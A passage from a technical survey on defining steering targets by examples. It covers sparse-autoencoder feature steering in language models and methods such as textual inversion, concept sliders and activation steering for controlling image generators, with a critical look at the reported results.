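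Templeton and colleagues found a feature that is active on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes, which they call "transit infrastructure". It is also weakly active on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts, so the label may be too narrow. Perhaps the feature represents ways of getting through or across something, for which English has no everyday word. The researchers suspect that many features represent something more specific than anyone can tell from the example texts.

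An unnamed feature is also hard to find in a dictionary of millions because it can't be searched for by name, but examples of the target offer another way to look for it.

### From exemplars to a feature

To find features to steer with, researchers run the model on texts that show the target and texts that do not, encode the activations with a sparse autoencoder, and rank the features by how much their average values differ between the two sets. They then steer with the top-ranked features. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) uses this procedure to investigate why small chat models give such similar answers to questions like "what fascinates you?" Qwen3-1.7B, for instance, repeatedly mentioned consciousness and the nature of reality.

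They collected 4,000 answers from Qwen, half to introspective questions and half to practical requests, such as a recipe for tomato soup. They then sorted the answers into three groups. Group A contained 1,633 introspective answers with at least one of eight nouns such as "consciousness", group B contained 367 introspective answers without them, and group C contained 1,994 practical answers. Each feature's score was

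*s*ᵢ = ½[*z*(*A* − *B*)ᵢ + *z*(*A* − *C*)ᵢ],

where *A*, *B* and *C* are the feature's average values in the three groups and *z* puts the two differences on a common scale. Comparing A with B holds the questions constant, much as neutral rewrites hold the subject of a column constant. With an example-defined target, the exemplars would take the place of group A.

Because the score uses averages, a feature that is extremely active in a few texts can outrank one that is moderately active in all of them. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen checked the ranking by redrawing the texts at random 500 times, and the 12 leading features they examined stayed in the top 50 every time. They also shuffled the texts among the groups 200 times. The largest difference in the real data was 31.55, far above the shuffled average of 1.43. Neither check would be very informative with only three sample emails.

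Suppressing the leading feature reduced the share of introspective answers with philosophical words from 93 to 9 percent. Amplifying it put such words into 53 to 73 percent of the answers to each practical request, compared with none before, but made the text very repetitive. The same procedure worked better on Llama-3.1-8B, with an SAE trained on that model. Amplifying the leading feature brought its typical vocabulary into 50 to 80 percent of practical answers, and 83 percent of the answers remained free of repeated phrases. On Gemma-2-2B, the text broke down before the vocabulary spread.

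One can also use all the feature differences at once. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) average the feature values within a positive and a negative group of images, take the difference, and decode it into a single direction. Because the decoder is linear, this direction equals the difference in means of the *reconstructed* activations. Keeping every feature therefore gives roughly the ordinary steering vector, minus whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so any advantage over that vector has to come from leaving features out.

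Choosing which features to leave out is difficult. Chatzoudis and colleagues tested their methods by classifying images with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Amplifying all of an image's active features raised accuracy by up to 4.1 percentage points. Features selected by comparing similar images with known labels raised it by up to 21.4 points, although much of that gain may come from the labels themselves. They conclude that the features most important for reconstructing an image are not necessarily the most useful for the task.

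### When a style is spread over many features

A dictionary is unlikely to contain a single feature for one writer's voice. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts need a larger dictionary to get their own feature, and hardly any writer appears often enough in a model's training text to get one. The voice would instead appear as a combination of features that many writers share.

Even Qwen's narrow philosophical vocabulary was spread across several features. At the layer that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered, 11 of the top 50 features were strongly active in group A, much less active in group B and almost inactive in group C. If 11 perpendicular features contributed equally to a style, each would have a cosine similarity of only 0.30 with the style's overall direction. Steering with the leading feature alone would then produce only one conspicuous part of the style.

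The obvious remedy is to steer with several features at once. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen summed the directions of three features, labeled "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos". At a coefficient of 500, 88.9 percent of the practical answers contained at least one of four philosophical words, while the philosophy feature alone had no such effect at the same coefficient. But the three directions are nearly perpendicular, so their sum is 1.91 times as long as a single direction and steers more strongly. At about the same steering strength, the philosophy feature alone reached 55.6 percent. Combining the features still helped, but less than the comparison at equal coefficients suggests. The texts in both conditions were also badly repetitive, so the experiment shows that the vocabulary spread, but not that the model could write well in this style.

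Choosing the coefficients is another problem. A columnist's style may need a lot of one feature and a little of another, and the right proportions may change with the subject. A natural start is to set each coefficient to the difference in the feature's average activation between the exemplars and neutral texts, but this tends to produce a vector close to the difference-in-means vector.

### Features that respond and features that produce

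Ranking features by activation finds features that respond to the exemplars, but these may not make the model produce similar text. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured these two roles separately. They first multiplied each feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into token scores, then used the 20 highest-scoring tokens as a summary of the feature.

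A feature's *input score* is the share of the tokens that activate it most strongly that also appear among those 20. To get the *output score*, Arad and colleagues gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplified the feature. They then measured how much this raised

*P* = (1 − *r*/|*V*|) × *p*,

where *p* is the probability of the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens, *r* is its rank and |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. The score is close to 1 if the feature makes one of its own tokens almost certain to come next.

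Two of their examples show the difference. A feature at layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. The model wrote about a teacher under moderate steering and repeated "school" under strong steering, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature at layer 22 has an output score of 0.81, and the top tokens for it are "hair" and its variants. Steering with this feature produced a fluent sentence about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess.

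Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma models. Features in early layers mostly had high input scores, those in late layers had high output scores, and those in middle layers scored low on both. Few features scored high on both, and steering with those few had odd effects. One had "contact" as its top token but made the model repeat "lenses".

Discarding features with low output scores raised the average number of a feature's 20 tokens that appeared in each steered text from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Discarding the same number of features at random changed little. Part of the improvement is built in, because the output score and the measure of success both count the same tokens.

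On AxBench, where a language model judges the outputs, Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over previously published SAE scores. Filtering accounts for only part of this, because their unfiltered runs also beat the published scores. It raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. AxBench also pairs each feature with a concept, so discarding a feature removes its concept from the average. A user who wants to imitate a particular columnist can't discard that target when its features steer badly.

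The output score is also a poor fit for style. Irony and long sentences don't consist of 20 favorite words, so a useful feature for either could score near zero. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, propose a selection method that needs no word list. They amplify a feature and measure the change in

*C*ₖ = −(1/*k*) Σ log *p*ⱼ,

the average negative log probability of the *k* likeliest next tokens. A large change in either direction means that the feature has a strong effect on what the model writes next.

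Features selected this way had average AxBench-style scores of 0.328, 0.399 and 0.289 on three models, compared with 0.233, 0.292 and 0.255 for features selected by output score. These are gains of 41, 37 and 13 percent, less than the 52.5 percent average gain in the paper's abstract. Wang and colleagues tried several groups of features and kept the best group for each SAE, which favors their method.

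Amplifying a feature can strongly affect the output without producing the behavior the user wants. A user who has examples of that behavior could instead amplify each candidate feature and check whether the model assigns a higher probability to held-out examples on other subjects. None of these studies tried this.

### Labels that do not name the effect

Researchers often check a feature's label by steering with the feature at one strength and seeing whether the output fits the label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that one test is too few. Their "steering grid" varies the strength and compares the effect of a single feature with the effects of several features together and of random directions.

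They tested Qwen's "AI self-disclaimer" feature on eight questions about the model's identity, with 12 answers to each question at each strength. The label came from the texts in group A that activated the feature most, which typically began by denying that the model had personal thoughts or emotions. If the label named the feature's effect, raising the feature should have made disclaimers more common or left them near their already high level:

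| Coefficient | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Disclaimers became rarer when the model was steered in either direction. At a steering strength of +500, it wrote like a philosopher and described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". Words typical of introspection rose from 0.6 to 15.2 per 100 words.

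Most of these answers were poor text, however. Only 12 of the 96 at +500 had varied wording and no repeated five-word sequence, compared with 89 without steering. A standard check for repeated words and very short outputs flagged none of them. With any steering method, an evaluator who relies on such a check could mistake broken text for a new style.

The result on Gemma is cleaner but contradicts the label less, since the label seems incomplete there rather than wrong. Lowering a similar feature to −200 reduced disclaimers from 97.2 to 61.1 percent, as the label would predict. But every answer was also written in the first person plural, up from 5.6 percent, which the label doesn't predict. These answers were about as varied as unsteered text. A sample answer at +400 contained an insistent denial of being human, which also fits the label.

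Nobody knows how common such cases are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen applied a rule they had fixed in advance to Qwen's 50 top-ranked features, generating 12,000 texts. The rule flagged one feature, which they rejected on inspection, and missed the disclaimer feature itself. Their labels also came only from the answers they had collected, and texts from a broader corpus might have revealed the contemplative voice.

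### Controls with several features and random directions

When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed the philosophy, disclaimer and wonder features together, Qwen's practical answers broke down. Recipes kept their layout, but meaningless codes replaced some of the content. Suppressing any one of the features at the same coefficient left the recipes intact. This suggests that the features do more than their labels indicate, and that suppressing only one doesn't reveal this because the others compensate.

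Suppressing any three features might have done the same, so they also suppressed five other sets of three that were active in practical answers. This damaged the text in other ways, but none of the 360 outputs contained the codes, compared with 7 of 72 for the original set.

The damage could also have come from pushing the activations too far in any direction. To test this, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered with 50 random directions, which changed the length and angle of the activations by about the same amount. Only 6 of 2,400 outputs contained the codes, so the direction of the push mattered as well as its size. But the random directions still reduced the variety of Qwen's wording to 65 percent of normal, as much as suppressing the philosophy feature at that strength did. Researchers therefore need to compare feature-steered text with randomly steered text before attributing its differences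 from the default to the feature.

The evidence that combining the features mattered is weaker. Suppressing the philosophy feature alone, about as hard as the three together, produced the codes in 1 of 90 outputs, and the confidence interval for that rate slightly overlaps the one for all three. On Llama, 20.8 percent of practical answers became degenerate when three features were suppressed together, 12.5 percent when one was suppressed equally hard, and none with random directions. With samples this small, the difference between one feature and three could be chance.

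### Effects that change with the context

Even a correctly labeled feature can affect different words in different texts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (July 2026) measured this in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, using Gemma-2-2B and three types of SAE. For each context in which a feature was active, they removed it from the SAE's reconstruction and recorded how the score of every possible next token changed. They compared these changes across up to 64 contexts. The simplest measure is the average cosine similarity between the changes in every pair of contexts, which is near 1 if removing the feature always has the same effect.

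The researchers expected the result of steering to depend on the feature's role. "Value-like" features hold information that stays the same, such as which country a city is in. "Pointer-like" features support an operation whose output depends on the text, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt.

Few value-like or pointer-like features had consistent effects. The three SAEs had 10,632 value-like features with enough data. Only 25 of these had effects in a single consistent direction, and about 19 percent had effects that varied within a few directions. Of 239 pointer-like features, three had effects in one direction, three had effects that varied within a few, 74 had diffuse effects, and 159 fit none of these categories. These counts depend on cutoffs that Hoang and colleagues chose and do not regard as universal. They also removed features at their natural strength, and strong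 amplification could have more uniform effects.

A feature with inconsistent effects can still be important. In one task, the model had to give the label that the prompt assigned to certain words. Removing nine pointer-like features lowered its accuracy from 100 to 18.4 percent, while removing nine other features that were similarly active left it at 93.6 percent on average.

Style may well resemble the pointer-like case. Irony about a minister and irony about a train delay need different words, so a feature that reliably produced irony would still make different tokens more likely each time. Hoang and colleagues' results give reason not to judge a style feature by a list of words it promotes, as the output score does. They are weaker evidence about whether readers would find the feature's effect consistent, since nobody in this study read any steered text.

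### Whether interpretable features steer better

Users might try to avoid these problems by choosing features with clear labels. Wang and colleagues tested a related idea, whether more interpretable SAEs are better for steering, by training 90 SAEs across three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. A language model described each sampled feature from texts that activated it, then predicted which new texts would activate it. The interpretability score is the share of correct predictions. To measure steering, a judge rated whether the output expressed the concept, followed the instruction and remained fluent.

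The more interpretable SAEs steered somewhat better. Kendall's rank correlation was 0.298, meaning that the SAE with the higher interpretability score also had the higher steering score in about 65 percent of pairs. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs and slightly negative among some of the least sparse, though each sparsity level had only 15 SAEs.

Wang and colleagues then selected features by the change in token confidence and compared their interpretability with the resulting percentage improvement. The correlation was −0.069, which is not reliably different from zero. They conclude that interpretability is irrelevant, or even harmful, for the features that steer best.

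The test does not fully support this conclusion. An SAE that improves from 0.10 to 0.30 gains 200 percent, while one that improves from 0.20 to 0.40 gains only 100 percent but still steers better. If the more interpretable SAEs started with higher scores, they could remain ahead without larger percentage gains. The study also compares whole SAEs, so it cannot show whether features with clear labels steer better than others in the same dictionary.

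### Features that behaved as labeled

Amplifying some features changes a model's behavior in the way their labels suggest, even in contexts where the features are normally inactive. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. They had based the label only on inputs that activated the feature, which included descriptions of the bridge in several languages and pictures of it.

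Their tests on code are more demanding because the feature's label implies a specific result. One feature is active on misspelled variable names, division by zero and invalid inputs in several programming languages, but not on a misspelling in an English sentence. Clamping it to three times its highest value made Claude invent an error message for correct code. Clamping it to a large negative value made Claude give the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. With a small change to the prompt, the same negative clamping made Claude rewrite the code correctly.

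Another feature is active on functions that add numbers, including those that do so only by calling another function. Templeton and colleagues clamped it to five times its highest value and asked for the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. Claude answered 3 and said that the function returned the sum. This feature corresponds to an operation, and clamping it had the effect expected from its label.

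Templeton and colleagues chose these features by hand, some because they were easy to interpret, and don't report how many others failed such tests. Readers could tell that the steering had worked because these features also have familiar names. For a style without a name, the user can leave the feature unlabeled and compare the steered text with held-out examples of the style, using steering along random directions as a control. But without an accurate label, it is hard to predict how the feature will affect text on subjects the examples don't cover.

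## Controlling visual attributes in image generators

People can see many attributes of a picture exactly but can't easily describe them, such as the shape of an eyebrow. Some are also easier to measure than a columnist's voice, because a program can count the pixels that an eye covers. Image generators are therefore good for testing whether examples can specify something that words can't.

### From noise to a picture

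A diffusion model makes images by removing noise. During training, a program adds random noise *ε* to an image. The network then has to predict that noise from the noisy image *x*ₜ, the caption *c* and the step *t*, which indicates how much noise there is. Training minimizes

‖*ε* − *ε̂*(*x*ₜ, *c*, *t*)‖²,

where *ε̂* is the network's prediction. To generate a new image, the program starts with pure noise and repeatedly subtracts part of the noise that the network predicts, over anything from four to several dozen steps. The prompt influences every prediction. A text encoder looks up an embedding for each token, processes these embeddings and passes the result to the network, so the same starting noise turns into different pictures under different prompts.

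The phrase "thick, arched eyebrows" fits many shapes, and the captions in the training data probably seldom describe eyebrows more precisely. Users also tend to want different eyebrows on the same face, but Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) note in *Concept Sliders* that changing the prompt often alters the whole structure of the image. A prompt therefore has to specify the shape and keep everything else the same. Examples can help with both, but only if they show what should stay the same as well as what should change.

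### Learning a word from a few images

*An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf et al., 2022) introduced textual inversion, which adds a word to the generator's vocabulary. It is the image counterpart of the trained words for language models described earlier. The user supplies three to five images of an object and chooses a placeholder, *S*\*. The placeholder's embedding starts as a copy of the embedding of an ordinary word for the object, such as "sculpture" or "cat".

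At each training step, the program adds noise to one or more of the images, and the model tries to remove it under a neutral prompt such as "A photo of *S*\*". Gradient descent then adjusts the embedding *v* to reduce the error:

*v*\* = arg min over *v* of the average of ‖*ε* − *ε̂*(*x*ₜ, *c*(*y*), *t*)‖².

Here *y* is the prompt containing *S*\*, and *c*(*y*) is the text encoder's output. The encoder and the diffusion network stay fixed, so training changes only one vector. After 5,000 steps, which took about two hours, the user can write prompts such as "an oil painting of *S*\*". To learn a style instead of an object, Gal and colleagues trained with prompts of the form "A painting in the style of *S*\*". (Other methods look for a hard prompt, made of real tokens, that reproduces the images.)

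Gal and colleagues compared the learned word with human descriptions. They showed people four images of an object and asked for a caption that would let an artist recreate it. For each object, they collected five captions of up to 12 words and five of up to 30. They scored likeness by generating 64 images and using CLIP, the model that matches images with text, to measure their average similarity to the exemplars. They scored editability by generating images from prompts such as "A photo of *S*\* on the moon" and measuring how well the images matched the rest of the prompt.

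The learned word did better than the captions on both measures, and people who ranked the outputs agreed. Gal and colleagues suspect that a long caption weakens the effect of the rest of the prompt. The exemplars clearly steered this generator better than the descriptions did, but the captions were short, and their writers could not revise them after seeing the resulting images. The generator was also a 2022 model with 1.4 billion parameters, and a current one might make better use of a full page of description.

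Images generated with the learned word scored about as high for likeness as real images from the training set, but the score comes from CLIP, which is not very sensitive to exact shape. A high score therefore doesn't establish near-perfect imitation. Gal and colleagues acknowledge that their method may struggle with precise shapes and capture only the "semantic" essence of an object, which is a serious weakness for anyone who needs an exact detail, such as the shape of a particular eyebrow.

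Using two or three learned words instead of one brought no clear gain in likeness and made the object much harder to edit. With a single word, raising the learning rate improved the likeness but reduced editability, and lowering it did the reverse.

Textual inversion also can't distinguish the target from everything else the exemplars share. Suppose the target is large eyes, and most of the large-eyed people in the exemplar portraits also have blue eyes. An embedding that encodes blue eyes reconstructs these portraits better, so training favors it. Varied backgrounds can keep the embedding from encoding any one background, but nothing in the training data shows the same face with ordinary eyes. The method has only positive examples, so it learns the subject of the images rather than the difference between large and ordinary eyes.

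### Sliders from prompts and from image pairs

A concept slider learns a difference. It is a LoRA adapter, and it changes the weights *W*₀ of a layer to

*W* = *W*₀ + *αBA*,

where *B* and *A* are small trained matrices and *α* is the scale. At *α* = 0 the generator is unchanged. Raising *α* strengthens the attribute without retraining, and a negative value pushes the image the other way.

In the text version, three prompts define the slider, such as "person", "old person" and "young person". Training adjusts the adapter so that its prediction for the neutral prompt *c* approaches

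*ε̂*(*x*ₜ, *c*, *t*) + *η*[*ε̂*(*x*ₜ, *c*₊, *t*) − *ε̂*(*x*ₜ, *c*₋, *t*)],

where *c*₊ and *c*₋ are the opposing prompts and *η* sets the strength. The bracket resembles a steering vector, except that it subtracts predictions of noise instead of activations. Like the age direction described earlier, it can also pick up unwanted differences, such as race. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add the same race to both prompts, repeat this for several races and sum the differences. Since each race appears on both sides of a subtraction, it should largely cancel.

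The version for image pairs needs no opposing prompts. The user provides images *A* and *B* from before and after the desired change, and training minimizes

‖*ε̂*₋(*x*ₜᴬ, *t*) − *ε*‖² + ‖*ε̂*₊(*x*ₜᴮ, *t*) − *ε*‖²,

where *ε̂*₋ and *ε̂*₊ are the predictions with the adapter at a negative and a positive scale. The same adapter must help the model reconstruct *A* when turned down and *B* when turned up.

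A simplified calculation shows why this isolates the difference. Suppose that the adapter adds *g* to the prediction at positive scale and subtracts *g* at negative scale, whatever the image. Let *r*ᴬ and *r*ᴮ be the corrections that the original model's predictions need on the two images. The loss is then smallest at

*g* = (*r*ᴮ − *r*ᴬ)/2.

Any correction that both images need, such as one for blue eyes, cancels out, just as neutral rewrites cancel out a columnist's topics. In practice the cancellation is only approximate, because a real adapter's effect depends on the image.

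Gandikota and colleagues leave the adapter off for the first generation steps, when the model determines the overall composition. Switching it on later preserves more of the original image but weakens the edit.

### The eyebrow and eye-size experiments

Gandikota and colleagues trained sliders for eyebrow shape and eye size on image pairs. They used images to specify the eyebrow shape, but also added the word "eyebrows" during training to focus the slider on that part of the face. They show the eyebrow results only as pictures.

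The researchers measured the effect of the eye-size slider by having a program outline the eyes and calculate their area. The table compares the slider with textual inversion and Custom Diffusion, which learns from images by retraining the layers that bring the prompt into the network. LPIPS measures how differently an image-recognition network responds to two pictures, and identical pictures score 0.

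| | Increase in eye area | LPIPS distance from original |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 1.84 | 0.03 |
| Concept slider | 1.75 | 0.06 |
| Custom Diffusion | 0.97 | 0.23 |
| Textual inversion | 0.81 | 0.21 |

An increase of 1.75 means the eyes became 2.75 times as large. The slider thus reproduced 95 percent of the enlargement in its training pairs while changing the picture much less than the other methods. The other two methods also had the expected side effects. Textual inversion often produced blue eyes, and Custom Diffusion often produced blonde hair, both of which were common among the large-eyed people in the training images.

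The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other methods, which learn to depict a subject and weren't designed to edit an existing picture. It still supports the argument about contrast, because the slider was trained on images of each face with both smaller and larger eyes.

The comparison is weaker evidence on whether the images did better than words. Eye size is easy to name, but the comparison includes neither a prompt asking for larger eyes nor a slider trained on such prompts. Part of the slider's advantage may also come from its adjustable scale, since a generator may be unable to act on a description like "eyes 40 percent larger", even though it is clear.

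Gandikota and colleagues come closer to controlling features that have no name by using StyleGAN, an older kind of generator trained on faces. Changing one of StyleGAN's internal units can alter a single facial feature, which makes it easy to produce image pairs. One unit they used changes the cheekbones, another the width of the left side of the face, and a third the distance between the eyes. Sliders trained on these pairs reproduced the changes in a diffusion model, though the evidence again consists of pictures. People can roughly describe all three changes, but training the sliders doesn't require a description.

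### Comparing text-defined and image-defined sliders

*PairEdit* (2025) allows a more direct comparison. It describes a method that learns an edit from one to three image pairs without any text, and it tests the method against both versions of Concept Sliders. One adapter learns to reconstruct the original image, so that a second one can concentrate on the change. The second adapter's training target for the predicted noise is

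*βε* + *η*(*x*ᴬ − *x*ᴮ),

where *β* and *η* are constants and *x*ᴬ and *x*ᴮ are the clean images. Because generation subtracts the predicted noise, adding *x*ᴬ − *x*ᴮ to the prediction moves the picture from *A* toward *B*. Training takes about eight minutes on one GPU.

The researchers tested four attributes on 500 images each. In the table, a higher CLIP score means that the edited image better fits a description of the edit, and a lower LPIPS distance means that less of the picture changed.

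| Attribute | Text slider: CLIP | Text slider: LPIPS | Image slider: CLIP | Image slider: LPIPS | PairEdit: CLIP | PairEdit: LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.227 | 0.163 | 0.226 | 0.172 | 0.238 | 0.136 |
| Smile | 0.256 | 0.175 | 0.272 | 0.138 | 0.290 | 0.112 |
| Chubbiness | 0.233 | 0.142 | 0.233 | 0.175 | 0.242 | 0.082 |
| Glasses | 0.243 | 0.160 | 0.242 | 0.171 | 0.289 | 0.091 |

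The image version of Concept Sliders beat the text version only for smiles. For the other three attributes, it had about the same CLIP score but changed more of the picture. PairEdit did best on both measures for all four attributes. So how well examples work depends heavily on the training method, as it did for writing style.

However, all four attributes have names, and the CLIP score requires a name. The researchers chose simple attributes for this test so that the older methods would produce valid edits. Less ordinary ones, such as elf ears and dragon eyes, appear only in pictures. Many of the training pairs also came from existing editing tools such as SDEdit, which the paper classes as a text-based method, so someone had probably described those targets in words before the images existed. The results show that image pairs can control familiar attributes better than a text slider, but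 they don't show what happens when no description is available.

Newer editors can use an image pair without training an adapter for each edit. The user supplies a before-and-after pair and a new picture, and the model applies the same change. This is close to few-shot prompting with a single example. *RelationAdapter* (2025) describes a module trained for this purpose on 33,000 image pairs. By October 2026, *CrossPair* (2026) treated transfer from one pair as established and listed several earlier methods. These editors make examples as convenient as written instructions, but the user loses the adjustable scale unless the editor provides one.

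### Measuring an edit

An evaluation of an edit should check whether the intended attribute changed and whether anything else did. Researchers usually measure the change in the attribute by how much the edit changes the image's CLIP score, which measures how well the image matches a text description. *FreeSliders* (Ezra, Zisling et al., 2025) shows that this measure can favor the worse of two sliders. In its examples for age, glasses and cluttered rooms, the slider with the higher score sometimes barely changed the picture or changed it abruptly.

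They propose judging a slider by its range, its smoothness and how well it preserves the rest of the image. For range, they compare the pictures *x*₊ and *x*₋ at the two ends of the slider:

range = ½[*a*(*x*₊, *c*₊) − *a*(*x*₋, *c*₊) + *a*(*x*₋, *c*₋) − *a*(*x*₊, *c*₋)],

where *a* is the CLIP similarity between a picture and a prompt. An age slider scores well if one end looks old and the other young. Smoothness concerns the steps between, since a slider might jump from 20 to 100 without producing a convincing 50-year-old. For preservation, Ezra and colleagues average the LPIPS distance from the original over all slider positions. A slider that does nothing would get a perfect preservation score, so this measure is useful only alongside the others.

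Even a perfect edit has some LPIPS distance, because the attribute itself takes up part of the picture. In the eye-size experiment, the training pairs had a distance of 0.03, which is a better reference value than zero.

DreamSim is another measure of distance between images, computed by a model trained to agree with human judgments of similarity. It compares pictures as a whole. Researchers use it to limit how much an edit may change a picture, where a lower distance is better, and to measure the variety in a set of pictures, where a higher distance is better.

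The CLIP score and the range measure both require the target in words, so neither works for a target defined only by images. One could replace the description with reserved image pairs:

cos(*φ*(edited) − *φ*(original), average of *φ*(*B*) − *φ*(*A*)),

where *φ* is an image encoder. The score is high if the edit moves the picture in the same direction as the examples. With CLIP as the encoder, it would probably still miss small differences in shape. For eyebrows, it would be safer to outline them with a program and compare the outlines directly.

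### Unwanted changes

An overall distance doesn't show what else changed. For their text-defined age slider, Gandikota and colleagues therefore counted how often the person's race or gender changed in 2,500 images. It changed in 36% of images when they trained the slider on a single pair of prompts, and in 10% when they balanced the prompts by race. Prompt-to-Prompt, an editing method that adds a word such as "old" to the prompt, changed race or gender in 33% of images and had a weaker effect on age. Balancing the prompts reduced these changes, but it required someone to anticipate the problem and name the attributes to protect.

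Nobody is likely to anticipate every side effect of a slider. *CompSlider* (2025) shows a man who gains a hat when the user raises the age slider. Gandikota and colleagues report that their "delightful" weather slider sometimes adds festive decorations. This may be a fair reading of "delightful", since the word leaves open what should change in the image.

Researchers who used sliders to produce training data had to deal with these changes on a large scale. In *VIBE*, Alekseenko, Gordeev and colleagues (2026) built an image editor that follows written instructions. For part of its training data, they generated pictures with a diffusion model and edited them with sliders for surprise, age, chubbiness, muscularity and how tropical a scene looked. Each example combined the original, the edited version and an instruction such as "Make surprised {gender} smile a little".

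Because the sliders could also change other attributes, Alekseenko and colleagues checked the pictures with a program that estimates age and gender. They discarded any pair in which the gender changed. For every slider except age, they also required the estimated age to stay within three years of the original. They used a detector to confirm that each picture contained exactly one person. After filtering, 195,525 examples remained.

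The "tropical" slider performed poorly on average, so they used it only for scenes that suited it, such as forests. They also wrote prompts that left room for the edit. To make a man more muscular, for example, they started with "a man of medium build".

A user whose target is defined by images can copy this approach, but it catches only the attributes someone thought to check, so a filter for age and gender would miss the hat. Image pairs make it easier to find attributes to check, because any difference between the before and after images besides the target could end up in the slider.

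### Newer methods that start from text

Much of the later work on sliders makes them faster or smoother but defines the target in words. Ezra and colleagues removed the training stage. For the first few steps, their method uses only the neutral prompt, to fix the composition. At each later step, it runs the unmodified generator on the neutral, positive and negative prompts and combines the three predictions with the formula for text-defined Concept Sliders. The method makes generation somewhat slower, but it works for audio and video as well as images. In one example, the slider controls the condition of a car, with "brand new" and "wrecked" as the opposing prompts.

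They also found that equal steps on a slider rarely produce changes that look equal. They correct this by estimating where the attribute stops changing and respacing the positions in between, which as much as doubled the overall score. *Kontinuous Kontext* (2025) and *UniSlider* (2026) also give continuous control over the strength of an edit, but both train on written instructions.

These methods can't use an image directly as an example. In principle, a user could run textual inversion separately on the before and after images, then use the two learned words as the opposing prompts. Anything both words encoded, such as blue eyes, would tend to cancel out. However, each word would still capture exact shapes poorly, so this approach seems more promising for changing a style than for changing the shape of an eyebrow.

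Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, start from a single prompt, such as "picture of a monster", and look for the main ways in which its images vary. They generate about 5,000 images, encode them with CLIP and compute the principal components of the encodings. They then train one adapter per component, minimizing

1 − cos(Δ*φ*, *v*),

where Δ*φ* is the change that the adapter causes in the CLIP encoding and *v* is the component. It takes less than two hours to train 64 such sliders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that can also read images, labels each one afterward from pairs of pictures that show its effect.

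People compared grids of images made with random combinations of sliders to grids from the unmodified generator. They chose the slider grids as more diverse 72.4 percent of the time and as more useful 66.0 percent of the time. The slider images were also more varied as measured by DreamSim distance, and they matched their prompts about as well as the unmodified generator's images did.

The prompt in SliderSpace determines only the subject. No one specifies a target, so the user has to recognize the desired attribute among the sliders. This works for an attribute that people recognize on sight, but only if the attribute accounts for much of the variation in CLIP embeddings, which eyebrow shape probably doesn't. The slider labels need the same caution as SAE feature labels.

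### Steering vectors in diffusion transformers

Many recent image generators are transformers, like language models, so researchers can also steer them by changing their activations. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) computes difference-in-means vectors for FLUX.1, a generator with 12 billion parameters, using pairs of prompts with and without the target, such as "an elephant in cyberpunk style" and "an elephant". About 20 pairs are enough for most targets. Adding the vector introduces the target attribute, and subtracting the vector suppresses it.

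Konovalova and colleagues compute each vector at the first step of generation and reuse it at all the others, which works about as well as computing a new one every time. Vectors from a fast version of FLUX.1 also work in the slower version it derives from. In a test of suppressing nudity in the slower version, the fast version's vectors reduced detections from 605 to 156, while the slower version's own vectors reduced them to 152.

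Small attributes were harder to control. People counted the images that still showed the unwanted item after steering at the highest strength. FID measures how much the steered images, as a set, differ from the originals.

| Attribute | Without steering | With steering | FID at lowest strength | FID at highest strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 93.2% | 52.2% | 57.3 | 104.1 |
| Hat | 90.0% | 47.8% | 50.1 | 87.0 |
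| Smile | 71.8% | 47.4% | 59.0 | 94.0 |

Even at this strength, about half the images kept the attribute, while the collection as a whole differed greatly from the originals. The CLIP scores rose slightly, so a researcher who looked only at them would have missed this change. Konovalova and colleagues state that the method doesn't preserve the background or layout of a particular picture. It would therefore be a poor way to edit one detail of a picture, such as a person's eyebrows.

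SHIFT also depends on text at the first step. The picture is still pure noise then, and both prompts in a pair start from the same noise, so the entire difference in activations comes from the words. To compute a vector from example images, a user would have to add a moderate amount of noise to them, leaving their content recognizable, and record activations from a later step. The stability that Konovalova and colleagues found makes this worth trying, but they didn't test it.

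### Describing an image before it exists

Other researchers use words both to read a diffusion model's activations and to steer the model. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) trains a language model to answer questions about an unfinished image from the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5. A small network compresses the activations into 64 vectors and inserts them into Llama-3.1-8B. Training used about 2.5 million questions and answers, many about details the prompt hadn't specified, such as the color of a letter.

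After six of the 28 steps, this decoder answered more accurately than a vision-language model given the blurry picture from that step. The activations therefore contain information about the final image that is not yet easy to see in the picture.

To steer with the decoder, Yamamoto and colleagues write questions with desired and undesired answers. For a pencil sketch, one question is "What medium is the image made in?", with "Pencil" as the desired answer and "Photography" as the undesired one. They then train a LoRA adapter on the image generator until the decoder is more likely to give the desired answers than the undesired ones. The table shows how often another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, recognized the attribute in the resulting images. Each column limits the average DreamSim distance from the unsteered images, so that a method can't score well by replacing the whole picture.

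| Method | Distance up to 0.3 | Up to 0.4 | Up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation decoder | 40.6% | 67.6% | 81.2% |
| Concept Sliders (text version) | 16.8% | 56.6% | 75.8% |
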